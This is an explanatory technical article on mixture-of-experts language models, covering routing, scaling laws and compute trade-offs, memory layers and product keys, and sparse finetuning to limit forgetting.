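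Balanced routing can still be unstable. DeepSeek-AI traced sudden jumps in V4's training loss to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and routing seemed to make those values worse. One remedy was to choose the experts with a slightly older copy of the network's weights and do everything else with the current copy. Training runs about 20% slower with this remedy on, so the training program uses it only for a while after a jump. DeepSeek-AI says it does not fully understand why the remedy works.

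### From 1991 to the models of 2026

The idea is much older than the transformer. Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton proposed it in 1991 in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, where a gating network learned to divide training cases among several smaller networks. They wanted to stop subtasks from interfering with each other during learning, not to save compute. Efficiency became the main attraction in 2017, when Shazeer and colleagues built language models with layers of up to thousands of experts and ran only a few on each input. In 2021, the Switch Transformer simplified the routing to one expert per token (k = 1).

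DeepSeekMoE, published in 2024, made two changes that many later models copied. It split each expert into several smaller ones and chose proportionally more of them. A layer that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four experts a quarter of the size, the layer can pick 8 of 64 for the same compute, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations. Researchers call these smaller experts fine-grained, and they call how finely the experts are split the layer's granularity. Scoring every expert takes too much compute when there are very many of them, so designs with a million tiny experts use a shortcut called product keys.

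The other change was the shared expert, which runs on every token without any routing, so that:

layer output = shared experts' outputs + weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs

A shared expert can learn things that nearly all text requires, such as basic grammar, which several routed experts might otherwise each have to learn. This leaves the routed experts more capacity for other things. A shared expert is not essential, though. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 fine-grained experts and no shared one, and relies on balancing over the whole batch to let common abilities form among the routed experts.

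Three models with openly available weights show where this has led. The figures for the two DeepSeek models come from DeepSeek-AI's report, and those for K3 come from Kimi's model card. The activation ratio counts only routed experts.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per layer | k | Shared experts | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 256 | 6 | 1 | 2.3% |
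| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 2 | 1.8% |

Active parameters make up 3.1% of the total in V4-Pro, a larger share than the activation ratio suggests, because attention and the shared expert run on every token. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072, or about 66 million weights. The model's 61 layers contain 23,424 routed experts, which hold about 1.55 trillion of its 1.6 trillion weights, and each token passes through 366 of them. A router that scores 384 experts needs fewer than 3 million weights, so choosing experts takes very little computation compared with running even one.

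K3 also reduces the computation its routed experts need. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the layer first compresses each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. The routed experts work on the compressed vector, while the router and the shared experts use the full one.

### How routing differs from similar techniques

A router's scores determine which matrices multiply a token. Attention also uses softmax to turn scores into weights, but its scores compare a token with other tokens and determine how much information to bring in from each. Attention multiplies every token by the same matrices.

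Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them. The choice doesn't depend on the input, and all the neurons run after training. An ensemble runs several complete models on the same input and combines their outputs, so it takes as much computation as all of them together. A single expert, by contrast, is only part of one layer and can't produce an answer by itself.

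DeepSeek-AI also uses the word "expert" for complete models that it trained separately for mathematics, coding and other fields. It then trained one final model to imitate them all. No router chooses between these models, which are unrelated to the 384 experts in each layer.

Pruning deletes weights permanently, for every input. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) turns Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30.5 billion weights, into a dense model with 3.3 billion, as many as the original activates for each token. But the dense model uses the same 3.3 billion on every token and no longer has the other 27 billion.

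### Nothing in the objective asks for recognisable experts

The full training objective of a standard mixture of experts, as Wang, Bhagia and Min write it, has three terms:

loss = prediction error + α × balancing loss + β × penalty on the router's scores

The small coefficients α and β set the strength of the last two terms. The first term rewards any division of labour among the experts that helps predict the next token, the second rewards spreading tokens evenly across the experts, and the third regularises the scores. None of the terms depends on whether a person would recognise the division of labour.

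A router computes its scores by multiplying the token's vector by learned weights, so similar vectors tend to go to the same experts. Ahrac and colleagues tested how well routing works on similarity alone. They replaced the learned router with a rule that keeps a running average of the vectors each expert has received. The rule sends a new token to the experts whose averages are closest to it in direction, with biases added to balance the load. This spread tokens more evenly than either of the learned routers did, and perplexity rose only modestly. The result suggests that much of what a router learns is a grouping of vectors by direction. Those groups will make sense to a person only if the network happens to give similar vectors to tokens that we consider related.

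Spreading traffic evenly across experts also fits badly with human categories, which come in very different sizes. In V4-Pro, an even share for each expert is 6/384, or one token in 64. If a fifth of the training text were code, it would fill the quotas of about 77 experts in every layer, so no single expert could handle all of it. A subject that makes up 0.01% of the text could supply at most 0.64% of the tokens of any expert with a full quota. Nearly all of that expert's tokens would come from other subjects, however accurately the router recognised this one. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to collect a rare, dangerous subject in an expert of its own.

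Some design choices have nothing to do with meaning. In V4's first three layers, a fixed formula assigns experts based on the token's identity number, so the same token goes to the same experts in every context. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from South Korea's programme for a national AI, says its developers chose 256 experts to reach a target size and because the number divides conveniently among processors.

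Experts do come to handle some domains more than others. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, fed six models text from several domains, including mathematics, medicine and code. For each domain they identified the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most, taking the gate weights into account. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, and two samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Chance would give about 6%. So the models separate domains considerably, but not along the borders between experts. Experts with an unusually large number of one domain's neurons received a share of that domain's traffic 4 to 26 percentage points above their share of other traffic, but they still processed text from the other domains.

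## Efficiency: what sparse routing saves and what it costs

Sparse routing greatly reduces the arithmetic in training and also reduces it each time the model generates a token. However, a mixture of experts usually needs more memory than a dense model of the same quality, takes more time to move data between processors, and works best with more training text. Most published efficiency figures cover only the training arithmetic.

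### Training compute

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measure the saving with a ratio they call efficiency leverage:

efficiency leverage = FLOPs a dense model needs to reach a given loss / FLOPs a mixture of experts needs to reach the same loss

A leverage of 2 means the mixture of experts needs half the compute. To find out what determines leverage, Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first found good learning rates and batch sizes for each compute budget, separately for dense models and mixtures of experts, so that poor settings would not skew the comparison.

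The main experiment kept the compute per token fixed and varied the total number of experts from 2 to 256. The activation ratio, defined to include shared experts, ran from 100% down to 0.8%. At every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the loss kept falling as the ratio fell to 0.8%. Extra experts add almost no arithmetic, so weights that one token doesn't use can still be worth having because other tokens use them.

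In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found the same pattern at Amazon. They fitted a scaling law to about 150 training runs, with models of up to 79 billion total parameters. For any FLOP budget, the sparsest routing they tested gave the lowest predicted loss.

The size of the experts also affects the loss. Tian and colleagues define granularity as twice the length of the token's vector divided by the number of neurons in one expert, so smaller experts mean higher granularity. Loss fell as they made the experts smaller, until granularity reached the best range, between 8 and 12. When the routing was poorly balanced, larger experts did better. An earlier study had found that smaller experts were always better. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that study's larger experts and partly to its use of the same training settings for every model.

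They combine these results into one formula, where A is the activation ratio, G the granularity and C the training compute in FLOPs:

leverage = (A + 0.0163)^q

q = 1.23 − 0.0761 × log₁₀(C) − 0.117 × log₂(G) + 0.0167 × (log₂(G))²

These bases for the logarithms reproduce the paper's predictions. For an activation ratio of 3.1%, a granularity of 12 and 10²² FLOPs, q = 1.230 − 1.674 − 0.419 + 0.215 = −0.648. The leverage is then 0.0473^−0.648, or about 7.2. With 10²⁰ FLOPs it would be only 4.6. Halving the activation ratio at 10²² FLOPs would raise the leverage to about 9.4. Even an unlimited number of experts would raise it only to about 14, because the constant 0.0163 keeps the sum in brackets above zero.

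The main experiments stopped at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so a prediction for 10²² extends the formula about thirtyfold. To test this prediction, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. They trained both on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times the compute. The dense model learned faster early on, but the final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. Across a wide range of benchmarks, the mixture of experts averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0. This is only one pair of models, but the test was fairly demanding because the formula could easily have failed so far outside its data.

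Another way to measure the advantage is to give both designs the same compute and see which does better. In their work on EMO, Wang and colleagues trained a dense model and a standard mixture of experts with 1 billion active parameters each on 130 billion tokens:

| Test | Dense | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| Five tests with written answers, average | 41.5 | 51.0 |
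| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 33.0 | 37.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 12.2 | 15.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 2.7 | 5.2 |

The mixture of experts scored higher than the other model on every test. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The mixture of experts beat that by 12.5 points and the other model by 8. Its GSM8K score was nearly double the other model's, although both got almost every problem wrong. The comparison matches training FLOPs and data, but the mixture of experts needs more memory because it has 14 billion weights to store.

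### Whether the advantage grows with scale

Loss tends to fall as a power of compute, C: loss = a × C^(−b). The leverage would be the same at every compute budget if experts changed only the constant a, but would grow with the budget if they also increased the exponent b. In Tian and colleagues' fitted formula, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the leverage by about 1.26 at the settings above, which corresponds to a b about 10% larger than the dense model's. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) also found, from over 280 separate training runs, that the saving grows with scale.

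In 2022, Clark and colleagues concluded that mixtures of experts lose their advantage beyond a certain size, but they trained all their models on the same amount of text. Tian and colleagues reply that a mixture of experts needs more text to reach its potential, so a fixed dataset leaves it undertrained.

There is also a theoretical argument against a better exponent. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, proves an upper bound on the error of a trained mixture of experts. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is:

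error ≤ N^(−2β/d) + N/n + L × ℓ × k × log(eM/k) / n

N is the number of active parameters, n the number of training examples, M the number of experts and k the number active per token. L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the text, d the dimension of the data and β the smoothness of the function being learned. The term N^(−2β/d) is the error of the best network with N active parameters, and N/n is the error from having too few examples to set the weights well. The last term is the error added by having many possible routes through the experts.

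The exponents match those of a dense model with N weights. The number of experts appears only inside a logarithm, where increasing it makes the bound worse. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so real models can do better, and Zoubeirou a Mayaki's own small models did. With up to 8 experts for each active one, loss rose with the routing overhead, as the bound suggests. Above that ratio, the trend reversed. With 4 active experts, going from 16 experts to 64 cut the loss from 2.73 to 2.37.

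The theory therefore doesn't rule out a better exponent, but the evidence for one comes from curves fitted over a few powers of ten, so extrapolating far beyond that range is risky. The law that Sarkar and colleagues fitted includes a penalty for sparse routing that persists even with unlimited weights and data, so it predicts that dense models would do better at extreme scale. Sarkar and colleagues make no claim about scales that large, and their data don't determine the size of the penalty separately.

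### Memory

A mixture of experts has to keep all its experts in memory. At two bytes each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill 70 H100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A dense model with 104 billion weights, the number K3 uses for each token, would fit on three. Storing each weight in fewer bits, or allowing only the values −1, 0 and 1, reduces the memory both models need by the same factor.

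This comparison holds compute per token constant. Ludziejewski and colleagues instead ask which model is best if both the total number of weights and the training compute are fixed. A mixture of experts then uses fewer weights on each token than the dense model does, which would normally make it worse, but it can train on more tokens for the same compute. Their models had up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, and used one full-sized expert per token. They fitted this law:

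loss = m × N^μ + n × D^ν + c

Here N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and c a minimum that no model can beat. The exponents μ and ν are negative, and m, μ, n and ν all depend on the number of experts.

The law predicts that mixture-of-experts models can outperform dense ones even under these conditions. Ludziejewski and colleagues tested this with models of 1.1 billion total parameters, and the versions with 2 and 4 experts reached a lower loss than the dense one at equal compute. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a model with up to 8 experts outperforms a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens, where E is the number of experts. The rule is deliberately cautious, and at equal compute the model needs fewer extra tokens than that.

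Their law also gives the best number of experts for three common memory sizes, where 1 means a dense model:

| Training FLOPs | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Dense models are the better choice when memory is small and compute is plentiful. A small model that has already trained on a huge amount of text probably gains little from more of it, so extra compute is better used to apply all the model's weights to every token. A mixture of experts is therefore a poor choice for a laptop or a single graphics card if its developer has enough compute for a very long training run.

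### Communication and time

When experts are on different processors, token vectors have to be sent between them. If all six of a token's routed experts in every layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro were on other processors, sending the token's vectors out and the results back would move about 5 million numbers in the forward pass alone.

Experts also replace one large matrix product with many small ones. In one layout that Sarkar and colleagues selected, a layer processes 8,192 tokens at a time, and the router sends each token to 2 of 96 experts. A dense layer would multiply its weights by all 8,192 vectors together, while by their formula an average expert gets 171. In NVIDIA's V100 example, speed was limited by memory at 128 tokens and by arithmetic at 8,192. Sarkar and colleagues found that treating the experts' work as one large product can overstate the processor's efficiency by up to a factor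 of ten.

They built a model of these delays from timings on NVIDIA's B200 processors and used it to estimate how long a FLOP takes in different designs. On 512 processors, going from the densest to the sparsest routing made each FLOP take up to 1.70 times as long. Splitting the experts into smaller ones made it take up to 2.66 times as long. With either slowdown, a sevenfold saving in FLOPs would still save time, but much less than sevenfold. These slowdowns are relative to other mixtures of experts, so the slowdown relative to a dense model may be larger.

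Sarkar and colleagues then asked which model would reach the lowest loss on a given cluster in a given number of days. The sparsest model allowed was always best when they counted only FLOPs. When they accounted for cluster time instead, the best model had between 91.5% and 96.3% of its parameters inactive, across clusters of 128 to 1,024 processors and training periods of 10 to 40 days. In an example with 32 processors and five days, the sparsest model would not have finished training in time, and the best model for the cluster had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one could reach by then.

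The model that gets the most arithmetic out of a cluster isn't the best choice either. For 256 processors and 20 days, the best design used 12.4% of the processors' peak speed. It reached a lower loss than a less sparse design with coarser experts, despite performing about 36% fewer FLOPs.

Four real training runs supported these predictions, though not strongly. The two leading models had 250 billion total parameters with 8.5 billion active, and 126 billion with 5.6 billion active. The smaller one had finer experts and a lower loss for the same number of FLOPs until about 10²² FLOPs, where the two loss curves met. But the larger one ran about 1.2 times as efficiently, so it took the lead much earlier when the two were compared by processor time. Because the losses were close, Sarkar and colleagues call this an early validation.

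Published models are consistent with this trade-off. The inactive share is 95.4% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 96.3% in Kimi K3 and 96.9% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in or just above the range that Sarkar and colleagues recommend. V4-Pro's granularity is about 4.7, well below the 8 to 12 that Tian and colleagues found best when they counted only FLOPs. The exact optimum depends on the hardware and software, so faster connections between processors would favour sparser routing and finer experts.

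### The cost of generating a token

Using fewer active parameters also reduces the arithmetic for each token the trained model generates. In the comparison at 1.1 billion total parameters, the model with 2 experts needed 36% fewer FLOPs per token than the dense model, and the one with 4 experts needed 61% fewer. Both also needed less memory to store attention's keys and values for earlier tokens, which leaves room for longer texts or more users.

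The saving in time is less certain because generation often has to wait for weights from memory. With a single user and 8 active experts out of 128, the processor fetches only a sixteenth of the experts for each token. If 32 users each need a token and the experts are chosen at random, it fetches about 87% of them, and each handles only two or three tokens on average. The mixture of experts then moves nearly as many weights as a dense model of the same total size. With thousands of users, each expert gets enough tokens to keep the processor busy, and the saving in arithmetic matters more. Sparse routing therefore suits a large service better than a small one with several users at a time.

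### Whether experts add facts or reasoning

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi et al., 2024) argues that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning. A plausible explanation is that a model can store a fact in one expert and use that expert only when the fact comes up, so adding experts makes room for more facts. Reasoning probably depends more on how much the model can calculate for each token, which adding experts doesn't increase.

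*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) largely supports the objection. The researchers trained families of models with different total parameters, active parameters and numbers of active experts under fixed compute budgets. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more compute per token did better on reasoning tasks. Memorisation improved with more parameters, but reasoning was best at a particular ratio of training tokens to total parameters, so adding experts without adding data can hurt reasoning. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering changed these patterns.

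This is a problem for efficiency leverage, because Tian and colleagues define it by training loss. A mixture of experts that matches a larger dense model's loss may still reason worse. In their comparison, the dense model scored 48.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the mixture of experts scored 35.7. But the mixture of experts scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (29.8 to 23.7), and on a test of multi-step logic (61.3 to 55.6). The two were almost equal on GSM8K.

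Some of these differences may come from the tests rather than the models. The mixture-of-experts model scored 35.4 on the programming test HumanEval and 51.8 on HumanEval-Plus, which checks solutions to the same problems more strictly. A model should not do better on the stricter test, so the way the questions were asked probably affected the scores.

Wang and colleagues compared models with equal compute per token, and the mixture of experts did better on both kinds of task. Its largest gain, 9.5 points, was on the tests with written answers, two of which ask for general knowledge, but it also solved more mathematics problems. When the researchers trained the same design on a trillion tokens instead of 130 billion, its MMLU score rose from 37.5 to 42.4 and its GSM8K score from 5.2 to 13.9. This fits Nakamura and colleagues' finding that reasoning needs a lot of data.

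Experts therefore help with reasoning when the compute per token stays the same. The objection is stronger when they are used to reduce that compute. A leverage of 7 measured by loss shouldn't be read as a sevenfold reduction in compute for a model meant for difficult reasoning.

### Training data

For a given compute budget, the best mixture of experts is smaller in active parameters than the best dense model and trains on more text. The law from Ludziejewski and colleagues gives these figures for 10²² FLOPs:

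- A dense model should have 18.8 billion parameters and train on 89 billion tokens.
- A model with 32 experts should have 12.2 billion active parameters and train on 137 billion tokens.

Tian and colleagues found a similar difference. At 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the optimal amount of training text by their formulas is about 36 billion tokens for a dense model and 58 billion for a mixture of experts with an activation ratio of 7.8%. One likely reason is that each expert learns from only a small part of the text.

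A developer who runs out of text can repeat it. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) uses repetition to compare mixture-of-experts and dense models with equal total parameters, compute and data. The mixture of experts still performed better if its activation ratio was well chosen, and it did only slightly worse with repeated text than with fresh text. But for models with 7 billion parameters, going through the text more than twice consistently hurt performance. The subtitle of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) makes a more pessimistic claim, that mixtures of experts "overfit more to repeated data", meaning they are more prone to learning the training examples themselves instead of patterns that carry over to new ones.

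"More efficient learning" can mean using less computation per example or needing fewer examples to learn the same thing. The evidence for mixtures of experts is mostly about computation. In the largest comparison by Tian and colleagues, the mixture of experts matched a dense model with a seventh of the compute, but both models were trained on a trillion tokens. A dense model with all 17.5 billion weights active would probably have learned more from that text, but would have used about 20 times the mixture's compute.

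Results from Wang and colleagues show that a mixture-of-experts model can learn more from the same examples than a dense model that uses the same compute per token. It does this by storing many more weights, and a larger dense model could do the same. Sparse routing helps a developer who has plenty of text but limited processors, because it saves compute. But someone training a model on a small archive in a rare language is short of text, and a mixture of experts may make that shortage worse.

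## Experts the size of one neuron, and updates confined to a few of them

Smaller experts let a layer choose its weights more precisely, and the smallest possible expert is a single neuron. A layer of a million one-neuron experts could give each token almost exactly the neurons it needs, but an ordinary router would have to score all million for every token. With 512 weights per router row, that takes 512 million multiplications, more than the about 462 million DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses to run all seven of a token's experts in one layer. One-neuron experts are therefore practical only if the layer can find the best ones without scoring them all.

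### Finding the best of a million keys

Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, found a way to do this. They build each router row, which they call a key, from two halves, and many keys share the same halves. Two lists of 1,000 half-keys can form 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 different keys, known as product keys. The layer first converts the token's vector into a query of 512 numbers. It then finds the k best keys in four steps:

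1. It splits the query into two halves of 256 numbers.
2. It scores the first half against every half-key in the first list, and the second half against every half-key in the second list.
3. It keeps the k best half-keys from each list.
4. It adds up the two scores for each of the k × k possible pairs and keeps the k best pairs.

The scoring takes 2 × 1,000 × 256 = 512,000 multiplications, a thousandth of the original number. If k is 32, the last step compares only 1,024 pairs. Suppose k is 2, the best scores in the first list are 5 and 2, and the best in the second are 4 and 3. The four pairs score 9, 8, 6 and 5, so the layer picks the first two, both of which use the half-key that scored 5.

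This shortcut always finds the same keys as a full search. If a key's first half is not among the k best in its list, replacing it with any of those k gives a higher total. At least k other keys therefore have higher totals, so the key can't be in the top k.

### Memory layers and one-neuron experts

Lample and colleagues used product keys to build a memory layer. Each key leads to a slot that stores a learned vector, called a value, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of the chosen values. They replaced up to three feedforward layers with memory layers of 262,144 slots and trained the models on 28 billion words of news. A 12-layer model with one memory layer ran twice as fast as a 24-layer model without one and reached a lower perplexity (15.6 versus 16.0).

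A memory slot contributes the same vector to every token that reads it, apart from its weight in the sum. He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, replaces the slot with a neuron, which also responds to the token's vector x:

memory slot: g × v

one-neuron expert: g × σ(u · x) × v

Here g is the weight from the key search, v is the vector that the slot or neuron adds to the output, u is the vector of the neuron's input weights, and σ is a nonlinearity. He calls the design PEER. It runs eight separate searches per token, each picking 16 of 1,048,576 neurons, so each token gets its own small feedforward layer of 128 neurons.

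He compared four kinds of layer at two training budgets, replacing only the middle feedforward layer of each model. These are the perplexities on web text:

| Middle layer | 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 23.84 | 18.31 |
| 128 full-sized experts | 21.41 | 17.12 |
| Memory layer | 21.92 | 17.36 |
| One-neuron experts (PEER) | 20.63 | 16.45 |

Increasing the number of one-neuron experts from 16,384 to 1,048,576, while keeping 128 active, reduced perplexity from 23.47 to 20.64. Nearly all of the million experts were used at least once on the validation text, so routing had not collapsed.

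The experiment shows that one-neuron experts can beat very large ones, but not whether they beat the medium-sized experts in current models. Each expert in He's ordinary mixture was as large as the whole dense layer, far bigger than the best size that Tian and colleagues found. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict their finding that loss stops improving once experts become small enough.

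In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) trained much larger memories, with up to 64 million slots and 128 billion weights. On factual questions, a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the largest memory came close to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had used ten times the compute. With a smaller memory, a 373-million-parameter model scored 28.1 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, compared with 17.7 for the dense version and 19.9 for a mixture of experts. That mixture had only 8 experts and used one per token in the test, so it was a weak baseline by current standards. *UltraMemV2* (2025) reports scaling a related design to 120 billion parameters.

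Memory layers can't replace every feedforward layer. Berges and colleagues found that adding memory layers improved performance up to about three, after which it got worse because each one replaced a dense layer.

Tiny experts also run inefficiently on current processors. A one-neuron expert does only about one FLOP per byte of weights read for a token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. An H100 can read roughly 3,350 gigabytes per second from memory, but Berges and colleagues reached less than 400 with standard software. They had to write their own code to reach 3,000.

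### Looking up phrases instead of searching

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, remove the search. Their module, Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, uses a fixed formula to convert the last two or three tokens of the text into row numbers in large tables of learned vectors. The phrase "Princess of Wales" therefore always leads to the same rows.

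There are about 10 billion possible pairs of tokens, so many phrases share a row. Engram uses eight formulas for each phrase length, because two phrases that share a row under one formula will usually have different rows under the others. It also compares the retrieved vector with the token's current vector to calculate a gate between 0 and 1. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, the gate can reduce the retrieved vector's contribution to almost nothing.

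Cheng and colleagues tested how much of a model should be tables by moving weights from experts to tables while keeping total and active parameters fixed. The loss was lowest with 20% to 25% of the inactive weights in tables. At 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, it was 1.711 at the best split and 1.725 with experts alone. The loss rose again when tables held a larger share, because a lookup can't replace computation that depends on the wider context.

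They then trained two models of 26.7 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens, one with 72 routed experts per layer and the other with 55 and an Engram memory. The memory raised the TriviaQA score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 50.9 to 55.9. The larger gain in reasoning is surprising for a memory. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the memory supplying familiar names and phrases that the early layers would otherwise have to assemble. In support of this, the vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the other model.

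Engram also reduces the memory problem of sparse models. A router chooses experts using the token's vector, which isn't available until the calculation reaches the router's layer. Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows early from cheaper memory outside the graphics processor. Storing a table of 100 billion weights this way slowed an 8-billion-parameter dense model by only 2.8%.

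When Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory in the trained model, it kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They caution that the model had never run without its memory during training, so some of the loss may come from the disruption itself. Even so, the gap suggests that the memory holds much of the model's factual knowledge. But this separates stored facts from reading only broadly, and removing the memory would remove harmless facts along with dangerous ones.

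### Neurons without a nonlinearity

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, uses one-neuron experts in every feedforward layer and removes their nonlinearity. The layer computes

output = g₁(a₁ · z)b₁ + g₂(a₂ · z)b₂ + …

where z is the token's vector, aᵢ and bᵢ are neuron i's input and output weights, and gᵢ is its score from a product-key search. The sum includes only the k = 8 neurons with the highest scores. Each layer has 16 of these sums in parallel, each with its own pool of neurons, so 128 neurons run per token. If each pool holds 10,000 neurons, the token uses 128 of 160,000, or 0.08%. In Schug's largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the feedforward parameters are active on a token.

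Schug compared the new layer with dense layers, PEER and an ordinary mixture of experts, using models of up to 4 billion parameters and training budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The new layer was competitive at every budget. However, the ordinary mixture used 2 of 16 experts, an activation ratio of 12.5%. Current models have ratios of around 2%, so the comparison doesn't show that Schug's layer would beat them.

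Adding a nonlinearity back made the model clearly worse. At the largest budget, a 1.2-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 18.19 without one, 20.64 with Swish, 20.84 with GELU (a similar smooth function) and 21.09 with ReLU. The layer is nonlinear even without an added function, because different inputs select different neurons and the scores also depend on the input. For example, doubling z doubles both gᵢ and aᵢ · z, so each chosen neuron's output becomes four times as large. Stacking these layers is therefore still useful, even though a stack of purely linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer.

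Schug's largest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, is tiny by current standards. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that many in about four hours. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs by the usual rule of thumb, or 120,000 times as many. Training a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters on the same amount of text would take more than a million times Schug's largest budget. Schug matched the models by FLOPs rather than by time, and says that the savings may not carry over to training time on current processors.

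### What the linear maps reveal

Once the scores are fixed, each neuron is a matrix that reads the token's vector in one direction and writes in one direction. For example, a neuron with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 2) and g = 0.5 adds the first entry of the vector to the second. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it can write in, so the eight neurons in one sum form a matrix of rank at most 8, and the whole layer has rank at most 128. In a model whose vectors have 896 entries, at least 768 independent directions of the input therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

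This low-rank map is easier to analyse than a layer with Swish, because standard linear algebra applies to it directly. If the attention weights and normalisation are also fixed, everything before the final softmax becomes a single linear map plus a constant. But fixing the scores leaves out why those neurons were selected, which a full explanation would have to include.

Schug tested whether the choices are meaningful in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A token's list of scores identifies the map it receives, so Schug compared these lists across 128 new stories. Forms of "to be" received similar maps, as did punctuation marks. Characters' names were close to pronouns, which suggests that the maps partly reflect a word's role in the sentence. Some clusters of lists had no obvious connection with the input words.

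Schug also looked up the closest matches for individual words. For "dog", the matches included maps applied to other animals, and for the name "Max", maps applied to other names. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no apparent connection to the word. Neurons that share a half-key tend to be active together, so some of the grouping may come from the search method rather than the model's understanding of language.

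To test whether the maps affect the model's answers, Schug used pairs of sentences such as "The turtle was slow". Replacing one noun's scores with another's shifted the prediction towards the other noun's adjective. Even replacing the scores in every layer had only a moderate effect, which was stronger at the noun than at the last word before the prediction. The maps therefore carry some of the model's knowledge, but other parts, such as the vectors that represent the input words, probably do too. Schug reports no matching analysis of a dense model, so it is unclear how much the new design improved interpretability.

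### Whether confined updates prevent forgetting

His second reason for having a very large number of experts is that a model could keep learning by adding new experts and freezing the old ones. Lin and colleagues proposed updating only rarely used weights, and tested this on memory layers, where changing the value in one slot affects only inputs that read that slot.

Their method, sparse memory finetuning, ranks the slots for each batch with a formula from document search called TF-IDF:

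score of slot i = (reads of slot i / all reads in the batch) × log((B + 1) / (Bᵢ + 1))

Here B is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and Bᵢ is how many of those batches read slot i. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 such batches. Suppose the new batch reads one slot 500 times and another 50 times, while 990 of the general batches read the first slot and only 4 read the second. Ignoring the division by total reads, which is the same for both slots, the first scores 500 × 0.010 = 5 and the second 50 × 5.3 = 265. The second slot ranks higher because it is rarely read in general text. Training then changes only the values in the highest-ranked slots.

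Lin and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory of a million slots replaced one feedforward layer. Each token reads 128 slots. In their method, sparse memory finetuning, they taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact and updating at most 500 slots. They compared this with full finetuning and with LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. They measured forgetting with NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions not used in the training. The model's score on these questions fell by 89% after full finetuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory finetuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory finetuning as with the other two methods.

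A memory layer alone did not prevent forgetting. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot that a batch read, the model learned the new facts about equally well but forgot considerably more. Some of those slots probably help with grammar or other general tasks. Choosing the same number of slots by read count alone also caused more forgetting than choosing them by TF-IDF, especially with only 50 slots. The protection therefore came from avoiding slots used for other text, as the analysis of interference between old and new inputs would predict.

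Someone therefore also has to decide which knowledge to protect. When Lin and colleagues used TriviaQA itself as the general text in the formula, forgetting increased, because the ranking no longer identified the slots that other subjects use. Using NaturalQuestions instead worked about as well as using general web text.

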